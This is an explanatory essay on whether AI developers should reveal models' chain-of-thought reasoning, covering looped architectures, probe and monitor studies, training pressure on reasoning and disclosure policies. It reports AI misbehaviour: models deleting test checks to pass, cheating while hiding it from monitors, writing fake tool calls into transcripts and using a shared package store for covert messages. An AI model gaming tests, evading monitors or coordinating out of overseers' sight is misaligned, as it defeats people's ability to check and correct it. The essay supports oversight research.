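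His figure is of limited use to outsiders, who do not know GPT-4's depth. He also did not say how OpenAI counts depth, how many loops Astra uses, whether those loops share memory, or whether the figure covers one token or a whole reply. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four loops, assuming that Astra has fewer layers than GPT-4 but at least half as many. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than its predecessors', but they consider the cause unclear.

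### The loop count as a dial

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research welcomed the disclosure but replied that it was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could already get correspondingly better results by running Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the new design made it natural to scale up depth in future models. He wrote that he would be much less concerned if going beyond a few loops brought no benefit. Tech Brew quotes his warning that the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

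Looping differs from earlier ways of making models deeper because the number of loops can be adjusted. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary transformer has to train a new model with more layers, which is slower and more expensive, and cannot add layers afterwards. A looped model can go through most of its training with few loops and run with more later. Huginn was rarely trained with 64 loops but could still make use of them. A developer under pressure from a rival could therefore increase the hidden depth within weeks, and users would see only that the model had improved.

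The other half of the argument concerns imitation. Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might follow and take further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". He urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin expressed the same concern about a race, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*

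So the argument requires that more loops would improve a frontier model enough to matter commercially, and that any developer declining to use them would lose business to one that did. It does not require OpenAI to have made Astra hard to monitor. Nobody outside the companies has published evidence on whether more loops would improve a model of Astra's size that much.

### Whether greater depth would pay

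One reply to the critics is that Astra's depth is modest. A 32-layer model that loops twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once, and the Astra essay's author suspects it might be slightly easier, because repeating the same layers restricts what the model can compute. Twice the depth of GPT-4 is also close to what ordinary growth would have produced. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth grows with the fourth root of the parameters a model uses for each token, and those parameters with the square root of training compute. With compute rising fivefold a year, depth grows about 22% a year and doubles every three to four years. Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

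That is somewhat reassuring about Astra, but only if depths like GPT-4's are safe. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has asked specialists in circuit complexity about this, and reports that a limit on depth doesn't help much unless it is very low. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". If he is right, the comparison with GPT-4 shows only that Astra is not much worse than models that could already do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. His objection applies to ordinary deep transformers as well as looped ones.

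How much depth a model needs to evade a monitor is also uncertain. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents wrote fake tool calls, which are requests to outside software, into their own transcripts. Greenblatt argued that agents with extensive hidden reasoning could use such fakes to build a false account of what they were doing. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that twice GPT-4's depth would probably not be enough to plan this, but that ten or twenty times might be. It also cites a rough estimate that a model with six to eight times as many layers would be twice as good at evading monitors in one test. Extra loops may add less than extra layers, so these numbers are little more than guesses.

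A second reply is that developers may not want many loops. Each loop delays every token, because the model has to finish one loop before starting the next. The benefit of more loops also levels off. On a test of everyday common sense, Huginn came close to its best score after eight loops. On a set of science questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when it saw only the question, but kept improving up to about 32 when the prompt contained 25 to 50 worked examples. The result with worked examples is less reassuring, because companies increasingly use frontier models for long tasks with a lot of material to consider.

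Published models have mostly used fewer loops as they have grown. Huginn used an average of 32 in training, and Ouro, from 2025, used four. Loopie, which appeared in July 2026, uses two and is the largest looped model in the literature, with 20 billion parameters. These figures come from a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the Astra essay's author, who had not read most of the papers. The summary also cites experiments in which simple looped models deteriorated at between three and six loops and failed completely at nine. No published test covers more loops at frontier scale.

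If competition strongly rewarded hidden depth, companies that publish their designs should be increasing it too. Sheffield and colleagues find no significant growth in the depth of open models in recent years. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a partial exception. Its memory mechanism gives it more depth per layer than a standard transformer, which the researchers consider somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but mainly because it makes a long series of trivial adjustments to 16 numbers at a time. These adjustments could not hide dangerous reasoning, so the researchers treat the high score as a flaw in their measure.

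Competitive pressure to use deep looping is plausible, but on the public evidence it is not yet strong enough to force any developer to do so. OpenAI reportedly limited looping when it adopted the technique, so it had some choice about how far to go. According to Geiping and colleagues, looping can also be combined with a written chain of thought, and Astra still writes one.

### Reading reasoning that was never written

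The costs of unwritten reasoning would be smaller if developers could read it by other means. Researchers have tried several:

- A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise one property, such as cheating, from the numbers inside the model.
- The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an intermediate state, as if the model were about to write a token, and shows which words the state is closest to.
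- A decoder is a second model that learns to turn internal states into sentences.

In Huginn, a looped model, the rule for stopping early already turns the state after each loop into a prediction of what the model would write next. Someone with access can therefore also watch the prediction change from loop to loop, but this doesn't show why the model makes that prediction.

In August 2026, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov asked how much these methods recover in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* They used four versions of a Llama model with one billion parameters. One wrote out its steps, one answered directly, and two reasoned by feeding a few internal states back in as inputs. The tasks were school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

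Ferreira and colleagues gave each question to the model twice, once without a hint and once with a correct one, such as "I think the answer is 1020". If the model changed its answer to match the hint, they counted it as relying on the hint. A monitor then had to identify those cases from the hinted run alone. Every run it checked contained a hint, so it could not succeed merely by detecting one. The original models did not follow hints consistently, so the researchers trained them further until they did.

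The table shows how well monitors did on the datasets used to train them and on different datasets of the same kind. Each score is the chance that a monitor rates a random case of hint-following above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores for the training datasets are the scores for the other datasets minus the average changes the researchers report. The internal-reasoning model is CODI, whose internal states got less direct guidance in training.

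| What the monitor reads | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Common sense, familiar | Common sense, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Internal numbers of the model that writes | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Internal-reasoning model's answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| The same, plus its internal states via the logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
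| The internal-reasoning model's internal numbers | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

In mathematics, written reasoning helped show when the model had relied on the hint, because its last written step then differed from its answer 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. The logit lens recovered most of this advantage for the model that reasoned internally. On the common-sense questions, reading the text helped little because a model could easily write a plausible justification for the hinted option. A probe did better, and on familiar data it scored higher on the internal-reasoning model in the table than on the model that writes its reasoning. It scored highest, about 0.94, on the version that answered directly.

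These results support the claim that unwritten reasoning is not always harder to monitor, at least when the monitor knows what to look for and has labelled examples. They are weak evidence about frontier models because Ferreira and colleagues tested one very small model, on a behaviour they had trained into it, and did not include recurrent depth. The second internal-reasoning model, trained with step-by-step guidance, was no easier to monitor. Its decoder mostly produced the uninformative phrase "People …" on the common-sense questions, and the probe's score fell to 0.53 on new data, barely better than guessing. The researchers also leave open whether probes would still work after reinforcement learning, since models can learn to evade them.

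A probe can also look successful without detecting any reasoning. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny looped model on a task in which the input sometimes revealed how to earn the reward. Probes at every loop scored a perfect 1.0, but so did probes on the model before this training and probes on the input alone. The probes had apparently detected the leak in the input, so their scores don't show what the model did with it.

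Even a reliable probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to find out what the agents were trying to do, and could read this in the agents' chains of thought. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that inspecting a network's internals can fully replace reading its chain of thought, and they expect such inspection to become less effective as models grow.

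Probes also require a model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to their models do not normally give customers. The table's third row applies to any outsider who sees only answers, whether the developer withholds the reasoning or the model never wrote it.

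## The argument that readable reasoning is technically hard to keep and to publish

Even a developer that isn't worried about copying or saving tokens has to decide whether training should shape a model's chain of thought. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while still misbehaving, so the text no longer helps anyone catch misconduct. If the developer leaves the text alone, it may contain dangerous instructions, private information or passages that make no sense to a customer. OpenAI gave a version of this dilemma as its main reason for hiding o1's reasoning.

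How much secrecy the dilemma justifies depends on how easily training spoils the text and on who would be reading it.

### Penalising bad thoughts

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) describes a test of what happens when training punishes bad reasoning. The researchers gave a reasoning model partly finished programs and told it to make all the tests pass. The model alternated between writing reasoning and taking actions, such as viewing and editing files. It often cheated, and often wrote out its plan first. In one case it wrote that it could skip every test by adding a short function, and then did so.

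A second model, GPT-4o, monitored the first for cheating. It caught far more cheating when it read both the reasoning and the actions than when it read only the actions. Hardly any cheats showed up only in the actions. The model being trained also found two cheats that worked in nearly every task, and OpenAI staff manually patched the faults that allowed them.

The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. Suppose, with invented figures, that passing the tests earns 1 point, a flag subtracts 1 point, and honest attempts at a hard task succeed 30% of the time. Without the penalty, cheating earns 1 point even if the model admits it in its reasoning, while honest work earns 0.3 on average. With the penalty, cheating openly earns 0, less than honest work. But cheating without writing about it still earns 1 point, and once the model happens to do that,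 training reinforces it.

The results fit this pattern. The penalised model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the original, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one example, the model wrote "Nothing problematic here", discussed where a counter might be going wrong, and then deleted the check the program was failing. Its reasoning mentioned only in passing that the test could be adapted to the program's behaviour.

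In this part of the experiment, the monitor saw the reasoning but not the actions. Anyone who looked at the code would have noticed the missing check. The experiment shows that training can remove the warning signs from a chain of thought, but it doesn't show that the cheating becomes undetectable. Losing those signs matters more when the actions are hard to check. OpenAI's example is a bug somewhere in 10,000 lines of new code. The company recommended against strong training pressure on the reasoning of frontier models and advised extreme caution even with light pressure, because a developer may not notice when a model starts to leave things out.

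Later work has mostly supported the warning. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, reviews tests in which researchers helped models evade a monitor. Giving a model a specific plan for hiding its reasoning sometimes worked, an automated search for better plans worked more often, and enough reinforcement learning against the monitor led to complete evasion. Schulz points out that nobody has a rigorous way to compare the pressure in such tests with that in ordinary training.

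A monitor's penalty may not even be necessary. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so during reinforcement learning anyway. One run included a KL penalty, a common addition that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. That model learned to cheat with reasoning that did not match what it did, while a model trained without the penalty cheated and wrote about it accurately. In simplified form, the penalty works like this:

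adjusted reward = reward − β × log(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is the probability that the model now gives to the text it wrote, *q* is the probability that the original model gave to the same text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model would write "I'll hard-code the answers" once in a thousand attempts and the new one writes it in half of them, the logarithm is about 6.2. A bland sentence that both write equally often costs nothing. A model can therefore save some of the penalty by keeping its reasoning ordinary while it cheats, which may explain the difference. The comparison covers only two runs, and the researchers present it as a small follow-up.

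Developers also sometimes shape models' reasoning on purpose. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes versions of o3 and o4-mini that the company trained to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The rate at which the models withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that the models might have become better at recognising tests, and that its results depended on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. That trust is harder to justify because the training changed what the models reasoned about.

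This is a good reason not to penalise models for what they write in the chain of thought, but a much weaker reason to hide the text, because monitoring alone did no harm in OpenAI's experiment. The model stopped mentioning its cheating only after the monitor's verdict began to affect the reward. OpenAI suggested in March 2025 that a developer could leave the reasoning unrestricted and have a separate model summarise or clean it for users.

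### Harmful and private text

OpenAI's open gpt-oss models come with their raw reasoning. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI says this text is meant for analysis and safety research by those who run the models, and advises them not to show it to end users, partly because it might contain harmful content. For example, a model may go through part of the method for making a poison in its reasoning before deciding not to explain it.

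The other reason is that the text may reveal the instructions a business has given the model. A shop's customer service assistant might have a rule about when to offer a refund, and the rule might appear in its chain of thought as it checks whether a customer qualifies. Neither the shop nor OpenAI would want the customer to read that.

A warning label would not help with either problem, since a reader could still follow a recipe for poison after being warned about it. A filtered summary would help with both, and OpenAI recommends using a second model to review the reasoning and block harmful content from the summary. These problems are a reasonable ground for withholding raw reasoning from the general public, at least for tasks where such content is likely, but not from the business that wrote the instructions, which already knows them. OpenAI said that its own hosted models would not offer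 raw reasoning "for the time being". However, a business that uses a hosted model faces the same risk as one that runs gpt-oss, and could filter the text in the same way.

Harmful passages in a model's reasoning don't explain why a developer would withhold it from auditors, since many auditors test models for dangerous abilities and need to see such passages. Privacy needs more care, because reasoning about a real conversation can repeat a person's medical or financial details. A developer can remove those details, ask for consent, or give auditors the model's reasoning on test questions instead.

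### When readable reasoning misleads

Publishing a chain of thought can also give readers false confidence, because it may look like a complete explanation when it isn't. Researchers noticed this before reasoning models existed. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues changed models' answers by suggesting a wrong answer or by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions. The models' written reasoning did not mention these influences.

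In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models used their written reasoning to reach their answers. In one test, they put a mistake into the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. For example, if the reasoning on 7 + 8 × 2 is changed to say that 8 × 2 is 18, a model that relies on it should answer 25. If the model still answers 23, it got the answer some other way. They found that models relied heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks and largely ignored it for others, and that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks studied.

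In an experiment published in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models questions with hints and checked whether the models mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Anthropic concluded that advanced reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes".

The percentages are easy to misread. The score is a ratio:

score = answers that used the hint and mentioned it ÷ answers that used the hint.

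Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, uses the hint in 200 of them and mentions it in 50 of those 200. It scores 25% because it omitted the hint from the other 150. This does not mean that three-quarters of its reasoning is false, and the score does not cover the 800 answers in which it did not use the hint. The word "hide" suggests an intention to conceal, but a model can omit an influence simply because nothing in its training encouraged it to mention one.

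The score also varies widely with the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran a similar test with cues in general-knowledge questions. R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 39% in Anthropic's experiment. A DeepSeek model without reasoning training did so 7% of the time. Chua and Evans found evidence that reward models, which score outputs during training, make responses less faithful, and suggested that this might help explain the gap. In their results, reasoning models described the cue's influence much more often than their predecessors, but still often left it out.

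*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews later work, which found that unfaithful reasoning is also common in natural settings, where nobody has planted a hint. It treats faithfulness as dependent on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single percentage describes how faithful a model is. It also notes that monitorability varies sharply between model families.

Hint tests also involve reasoning that a model does not need to write down. Schulz cites research by Emmons and colleagues which found that current models report their steps faithfully when they cannot reach the answer without writing them. A safety argument could therefore claim that a model cannot carry out a dangerous plan without written reasoning, and that a monitor would recognise the plan in the text. The first claim is hard to test because a model can move its working into the final answer, benefit from meaningless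 filler tokens, or deliberately underperform.

The risk of misleading people justifies a warning that the reasoning text may leave out things that affected the answer. Replacing the text with a summary doesn't remove that risk, because a summary of a misleading explanation is still misleading. Auditors also need the text itself to study how often it misleads.

### Reasoning that people struggle to read

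Reinforcement learning often scores only the final answer. Training then reinforces any reasoning that leads to a right answer, whether or not a person could follow it, so the model's language can drift. Schulz uses the term "encoded reasoning" for text that helps the model but whose meaning is not apparent to people or other models. He divides it into linguistic drift, steganography (hiding a message in innocent-looking text) and alien reasoning.

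The samples from OpenAI's March 2025 research already show some drift from ordinary prose. In the sample where the model deleted a check, it wrote "Depurate differently" when it changed its approach. The phrase is hardly English, though the Spanish verb *depurar* means to debug. Elsewhere the models dropped small words, as in "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." A programmer can follow this without much trouble. The samples are evidence that reasoning models were departing from ordinary prose in 2025, but not that they were using a code, and there are too few to show how common the habit was.

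A developer could reward clear writing, but that would again mean training the chain of thought. Pressure on style may be less harmful than pressure on content, since a model could describe its cheating clearly without losing reward. However, a grader that prefers clear and sensible reasoning may also prefer reasoning that contains no plan to cheat. Schulz proposes trying to extract a readable version from the unreadable reasoning instead. This leaves the original unchanged, but someone has to check that the readable version is accurate.

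For most of the public, then, a plain-language version is more useful than shorthand, and a developer is right to offer one. The developer could also publish the original beside it. Researchers need the original most, because a fluent summary hides how far the model's language has drifted, which is what they would want to measure.

### Training that reaches the reasoning by accident

A developer that decides not to train on the chain of thought can still do so by mistake. Reinforcement learning uses many tasks, and different teams write the grading software for them. If one team gives its grader the whole transcript instead of only the answer and actions, the reasoning can affect the score.

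Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the reward system more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company reported that this happened in around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's reasoning, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because the company had been unclear about whether it wanted to prevent this.

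Redwood Research argues that the largest error would have been easy to find by checking 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance of such a sample missing them all is about one in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰). The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. To find that one, a developer could automatically alter the reasoning in many transcripts, leave everything else the same and see whether the scores change. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would take one person a couple of weeks, though it calls its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic wild speculation. It also notes that Anthropic's safety claims did not rely much on readable reasoning at the time, so protecting it was not among the company's top priorities.

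In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect graders with access to reasoning, and when it ran the system on past training, it found several affected models. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood was an informed outside group and had still believed otherwise, which suggests that outsiders can tell little from a model's behaviour alone.

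OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage. It found no clear difference between graders' scores with and without access to the reasoning, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. For a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Instant, it also repeated the training without the error and got the same monitorability score. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer mostly agreed, writing that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused.

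The remaining concern is that a small effect could matter in a very large training run. OpenAI's comparison could not distinguish the effect of seeing the reasoning from the effect of small changes in the grader's instructions. Those changes alone might plausibly alter 3% of verdicts, so an effect of 1% could go unnoticed. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, the affected text could amount to

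10,000,000,000,000 × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens.

That could be more training than in almost any published study of how quickly reasoning becomes unreliable. OpenAI knows the real size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive. It ran its own experiments, and all but one put pressure on more samples than the accident had. The review finds these experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but other properties may change faster.

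The review's example is a model that very occasionally mentions a wish for power in its reasoning and is penalized each time. The model might stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stay the same. The reviewer puts the chance that something like this happened at about 3%. A monitor would probably still catch such a model if it planned a harmful action, since the model would write about the plan. But a developer auditing the model before release would have lost a sign that something was wrong.

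Redwood suspects that two other effects of training matter more than these accidents. Both can occur even when graders never see the reasoning. Training on final answers can also change the reasoning, especially if the model does not distinguish strongly between the two. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that this is a larger cause of reticence in Anthropic's models than the grading errors. Developers also train new models partly on the output of older ones, so a new model can inherit habits from reasoning that earlier training had already distorted.

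The rule is still sensible, and OpenAI has since put it in writing. Its guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, state that automated graders used in reinforcement learning should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

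Accidental grading gives a developer no reason to withhold reasoning. It makes the reasoning less useful as evidence, and people who rely on it need to know that. Developers should disclose which models were affected and how much of their training was involved, as both companies did. If the full figures would help competitors, as the size of OpenAI's training run might, a developer could show them to a reviewer in confidence.

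### Letting auditors read untrained reasoning

If raw reasoning is unfit for the public, a developer could leave it untrained and show it only to auditors. OpenAI's 2025 experiment showed that reading the reasoning does not change it, and an auditor's report affects the model's reward only if the developer uses the report in training.

A developer could misuse auditors' findings by retraining a model whenever they found an alarming passage and stopping once they found none. The auditors would then in effect be slow graders in the model's training. Redwood Research warns that selecting against the cheating a developer has noticed may favour cheating that is harder to see. The company's own staff create the same risk when they read the reasoning, so this is no reason to exclude outsiders in particular. The remedy is to correct the cause of the behaviour, as OpenAI did when it patched its faulty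 coding tasks, without penalising the model for describing the behaviour.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering the assessors model checkpoints, training and evaluation data and monitoring systems, depending on what each needs. METR will be able to examine records of the model's attempts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, along with what the company's monitors flagged. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. One of their tasks is to find out whether reasoning about undermining safeguards would be detectable, which seems to require reading some of that reasoning.

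A developer can handle the risk of leaks by controlling outsiders' access, as OpenAI did in an earlier exercise. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test its monitoring system between July and August. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad summary given to the public.

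Critics think the new agreements are too narrow. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that they fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to and withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Leaving reasoning untrained does not require any of these limits. Technical infeasibility might sometimes be an obstacle, though, and Apollo has kept the right to explain publicly how any restrictions limited its work.

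The amount of text is a harder difficulty to overcome. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. One of the researchers, Greenblatt, described the agents' findings as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Auditors with months instead of days can check more of the transcripts themselves, but they will still need software to decide which ones to read.

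## The argument that developers could choose to be more transparent

OpenAI let the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident read raw reasoning that it does not show its customers. A company can therefore share reasoning with selected outsiders while withholding it from the public. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, treats secrecy as a decision about whether people can understand the AI systems they depend on. On this view, competition and technical difficulty influence developers but leave them considerable freedom. The main evidence is that companies selling similar products have shown very different amounts of reasoning, and some have changed their policies within months.

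### What developers have shown

The table lists what users and paying customers could see of each model's reasoning. Developers often show less through an API, the interface that lets customers connect their own software to a model, than in their own chat applications. The Claude entries come from Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* and its more recent *Thinking*, and the gpt-oss entry from OpenAI's guide to those models. Willison described what users could see of o1's reasoning on the day the model was released, and AIN's *OpenAI updates o3-mini* (2025) reported the change to o3-mini. The Google entry comes from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which compared several companies' documentation as of 22 May 2026.

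| Date | Model | What users and customers could see |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | A summary in ChatGPT; nothing through the API |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (open weights) | Raw reasoning, for all users |
| 6 February 2025 | OpenAI o3-mini | A fuller summary in ChatGPT, for free and paying users |
| Late February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Full reasoning |
| May 2025 | Anthropic Claude 4 models | A summary through the API |
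| August 2025 | OpenAI gpt-oss (open weights) | Raw reasoning, for anyone who runs the model |
| April 2026 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Nothing through the API by default; a summary on request |
| May 2026 | Google Gemini models | Full reasoning in a developer console; an unreadable signature through the API |
| November 2026 | Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models | Nothing through the API by default; a summary or short progress notes on request |

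As of November 2026, Anthropic's API has three settings for displaying a model's reasoning. "Summarized" returns a summary written by a different model, and "omitted" returns an empty field. "Updates", which Anthropic is still testing, returns only the short notes that some models write to the user between actions about what they are doing. No setting returns the raw reasoning, and customers pay for all of it whichever setting they choose. Several recent models may also refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer.

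Ansari reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered only summaries for the reasoning models it hosts. His account of Google needs some caution, because Zhang and colleagues describe Google as typically returning a short summary, and because Anthropic's documentation contradicts his report that Anthropic returned raw reasoning to customers who asked for it.

### Different choices in the same market

In late February 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both sold access to reasoning models that ran on their own servers, and they competed for the same customers. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning, while OpenAI showed a summary of o3-mini's. If the danger of copying had left companies no choice, Anthropic would have had to hide Claude's reasoning from the start. Anthropic also kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning visible when it moved to summaries with Claude 4, according to *Differences in thinking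 across model versions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which sells access to Claude.

A developer can withhold harmful passages without withholding the whole chain of thought. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output, Anthropic encrypted the passages that its safety checks flagged and returned the rest as readable text, although a filter of this kind can miss some harmful passages.

Both companies then changed course in opposite directions. About a week after releasing o3-mini, OpenAI began showing a fuller summary of its reasoning. It did this by adding a processing step, so the model itself had not prevented a fuller summary. Six months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss with raw reasoning, while still withholding raw reasoning from customers of its hosted models.

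Anthropic has become more restrictive about showing its models' reasoning. When it launched Claude 4, it said that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need a summary and that it could display the rest in full. It now says that customers never see the raw chain of thought, so length cannot be the reason for its present policy. Its documentation gives the reason as "preventing misuse", which could mean copying, harmful content or attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

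Much of this variation, though, depends on whether a model's weights are public. The developer of an open-weight model cannot hide the model's reasoning, because anyone who runs it on their own machine can see every token. DeepSeek could have shown only a summary of R1's reasoning in its own chat application, but that would have protected nothing. The decision for R1 and gpt-oss was whether to release the weights, so neither is good evidence about how much reasoning a company with a closed model could safely show.

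The companies that showed the most reasoning also risked less by doing so. DeepSeek was catching up with American developers and could gain users by being open. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five months after o1-preview and a month after R1 had given everyone access to a large supply of reasoning text. Showing Claude's reasoning therefore gave rivals less than it would have a few months earlier. OpenAI published the reasoning of gpt-oss but kept its strongest models closed.

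By 2026 closed models differed much less in how much of their reasoning users could see, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic showed ordinary customers the raw reasoning of its leading models. Competitive pressure would explain this convergence, although the companies may also have imitated each other. The earlier differences show that a company could sell a closed reasoning model with its reasoning visible, but not that a company with a clear lead could do so for long without helping its rivals.

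Anthropic's most recent restriction, however, looks like a choice, though a minor one. Since April 2026, new Claude models have returned no reasoning through the API unless the customer asks for a summary. Fear of copying is a poor explanation for this change, because a rival can turn the summaries on with one setting. Anthropic says the main benefit of omitting them is speed, because the answer starts to arrive sooner when the server doesn't have to send the reasoning. That is useful for software that never displays reasoning, but Anthropic could have offered it as an option and kept summaries as the default.

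### Whether DeepSeek R1 pushed rivals to show more

Competition might also reward visible reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and OpenAI expanded o3-mini's reasoning summaries 17 days later. Until then, OpenAI had closely guarded its models' reasoning and threatened to ban users who tried to make o1 reveal it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*.

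Several publications linked the two events. AIN, citing The Verge, reported that OpenAI made the change amid growing pressure from competitors, including DeepSeek. Asimov's Addendum says that R1's visible reasoning was hugely popular and put pressure on Western developers to follow, though it gives no figures. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* followed its writer's criticism, in the preceding days, that o3-mini showed so little compared with DeepSeek. The pressure could have come from users like him, who had tried R1 and noticed what was missing from ChatGPT.

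In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 January 2025, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would soon show a much more helpful and detailed version of the reasoning, and added "credit to R1 for updating us". Kevin Weil said in the same session that power users wanted to see the reasoning, and they may have wanted this before R1 appeared. When the new summaries came out, OpenAI said it had "found a balance" in which o3-mini could think freely and then organise its thoughts into a more detailed summary, according to Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). Altman also said in the Reddit session that he believed OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open-sourcing its research. He was talking about releasing research and models, not about what ChatGPT displays, although TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap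 with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) connects the remark with the new summaries.

Altman's remark is the most direct evidence that R1 influenced the change, and the close timing is consistent with that. But OpenAI still withheld the raw chains of thought, as its researcher Noam Brown pointed out while welcoming the new summaries. One user quoted by TechRadar found the displayed reasoning "more endearing and funny than the stiff response". A well-written summary can satisfy such users about as well as the original, and most users can't tell how much it leaves out. Competition for users can therefore give a company a reason to show something readable without giving it a reason to show the text an auditor would need.

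Customers can also give developers a reason to show less reasoning. A business that builds a product on Claude may care more about getting answers quickly than about reasoning its users will never see, which is consistent with Anthropic's explanation of its current default.

### What readable reasoning revealed about the Hugging Face attack

Developers have their own reasons to want readable reasoning, as the well-documented July 2026 attack on Hugging Face illustrates. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew mainly on about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

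The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a specific weakness and retrieve hidden data, called the flag, as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used a shared store of software packages as a message board.

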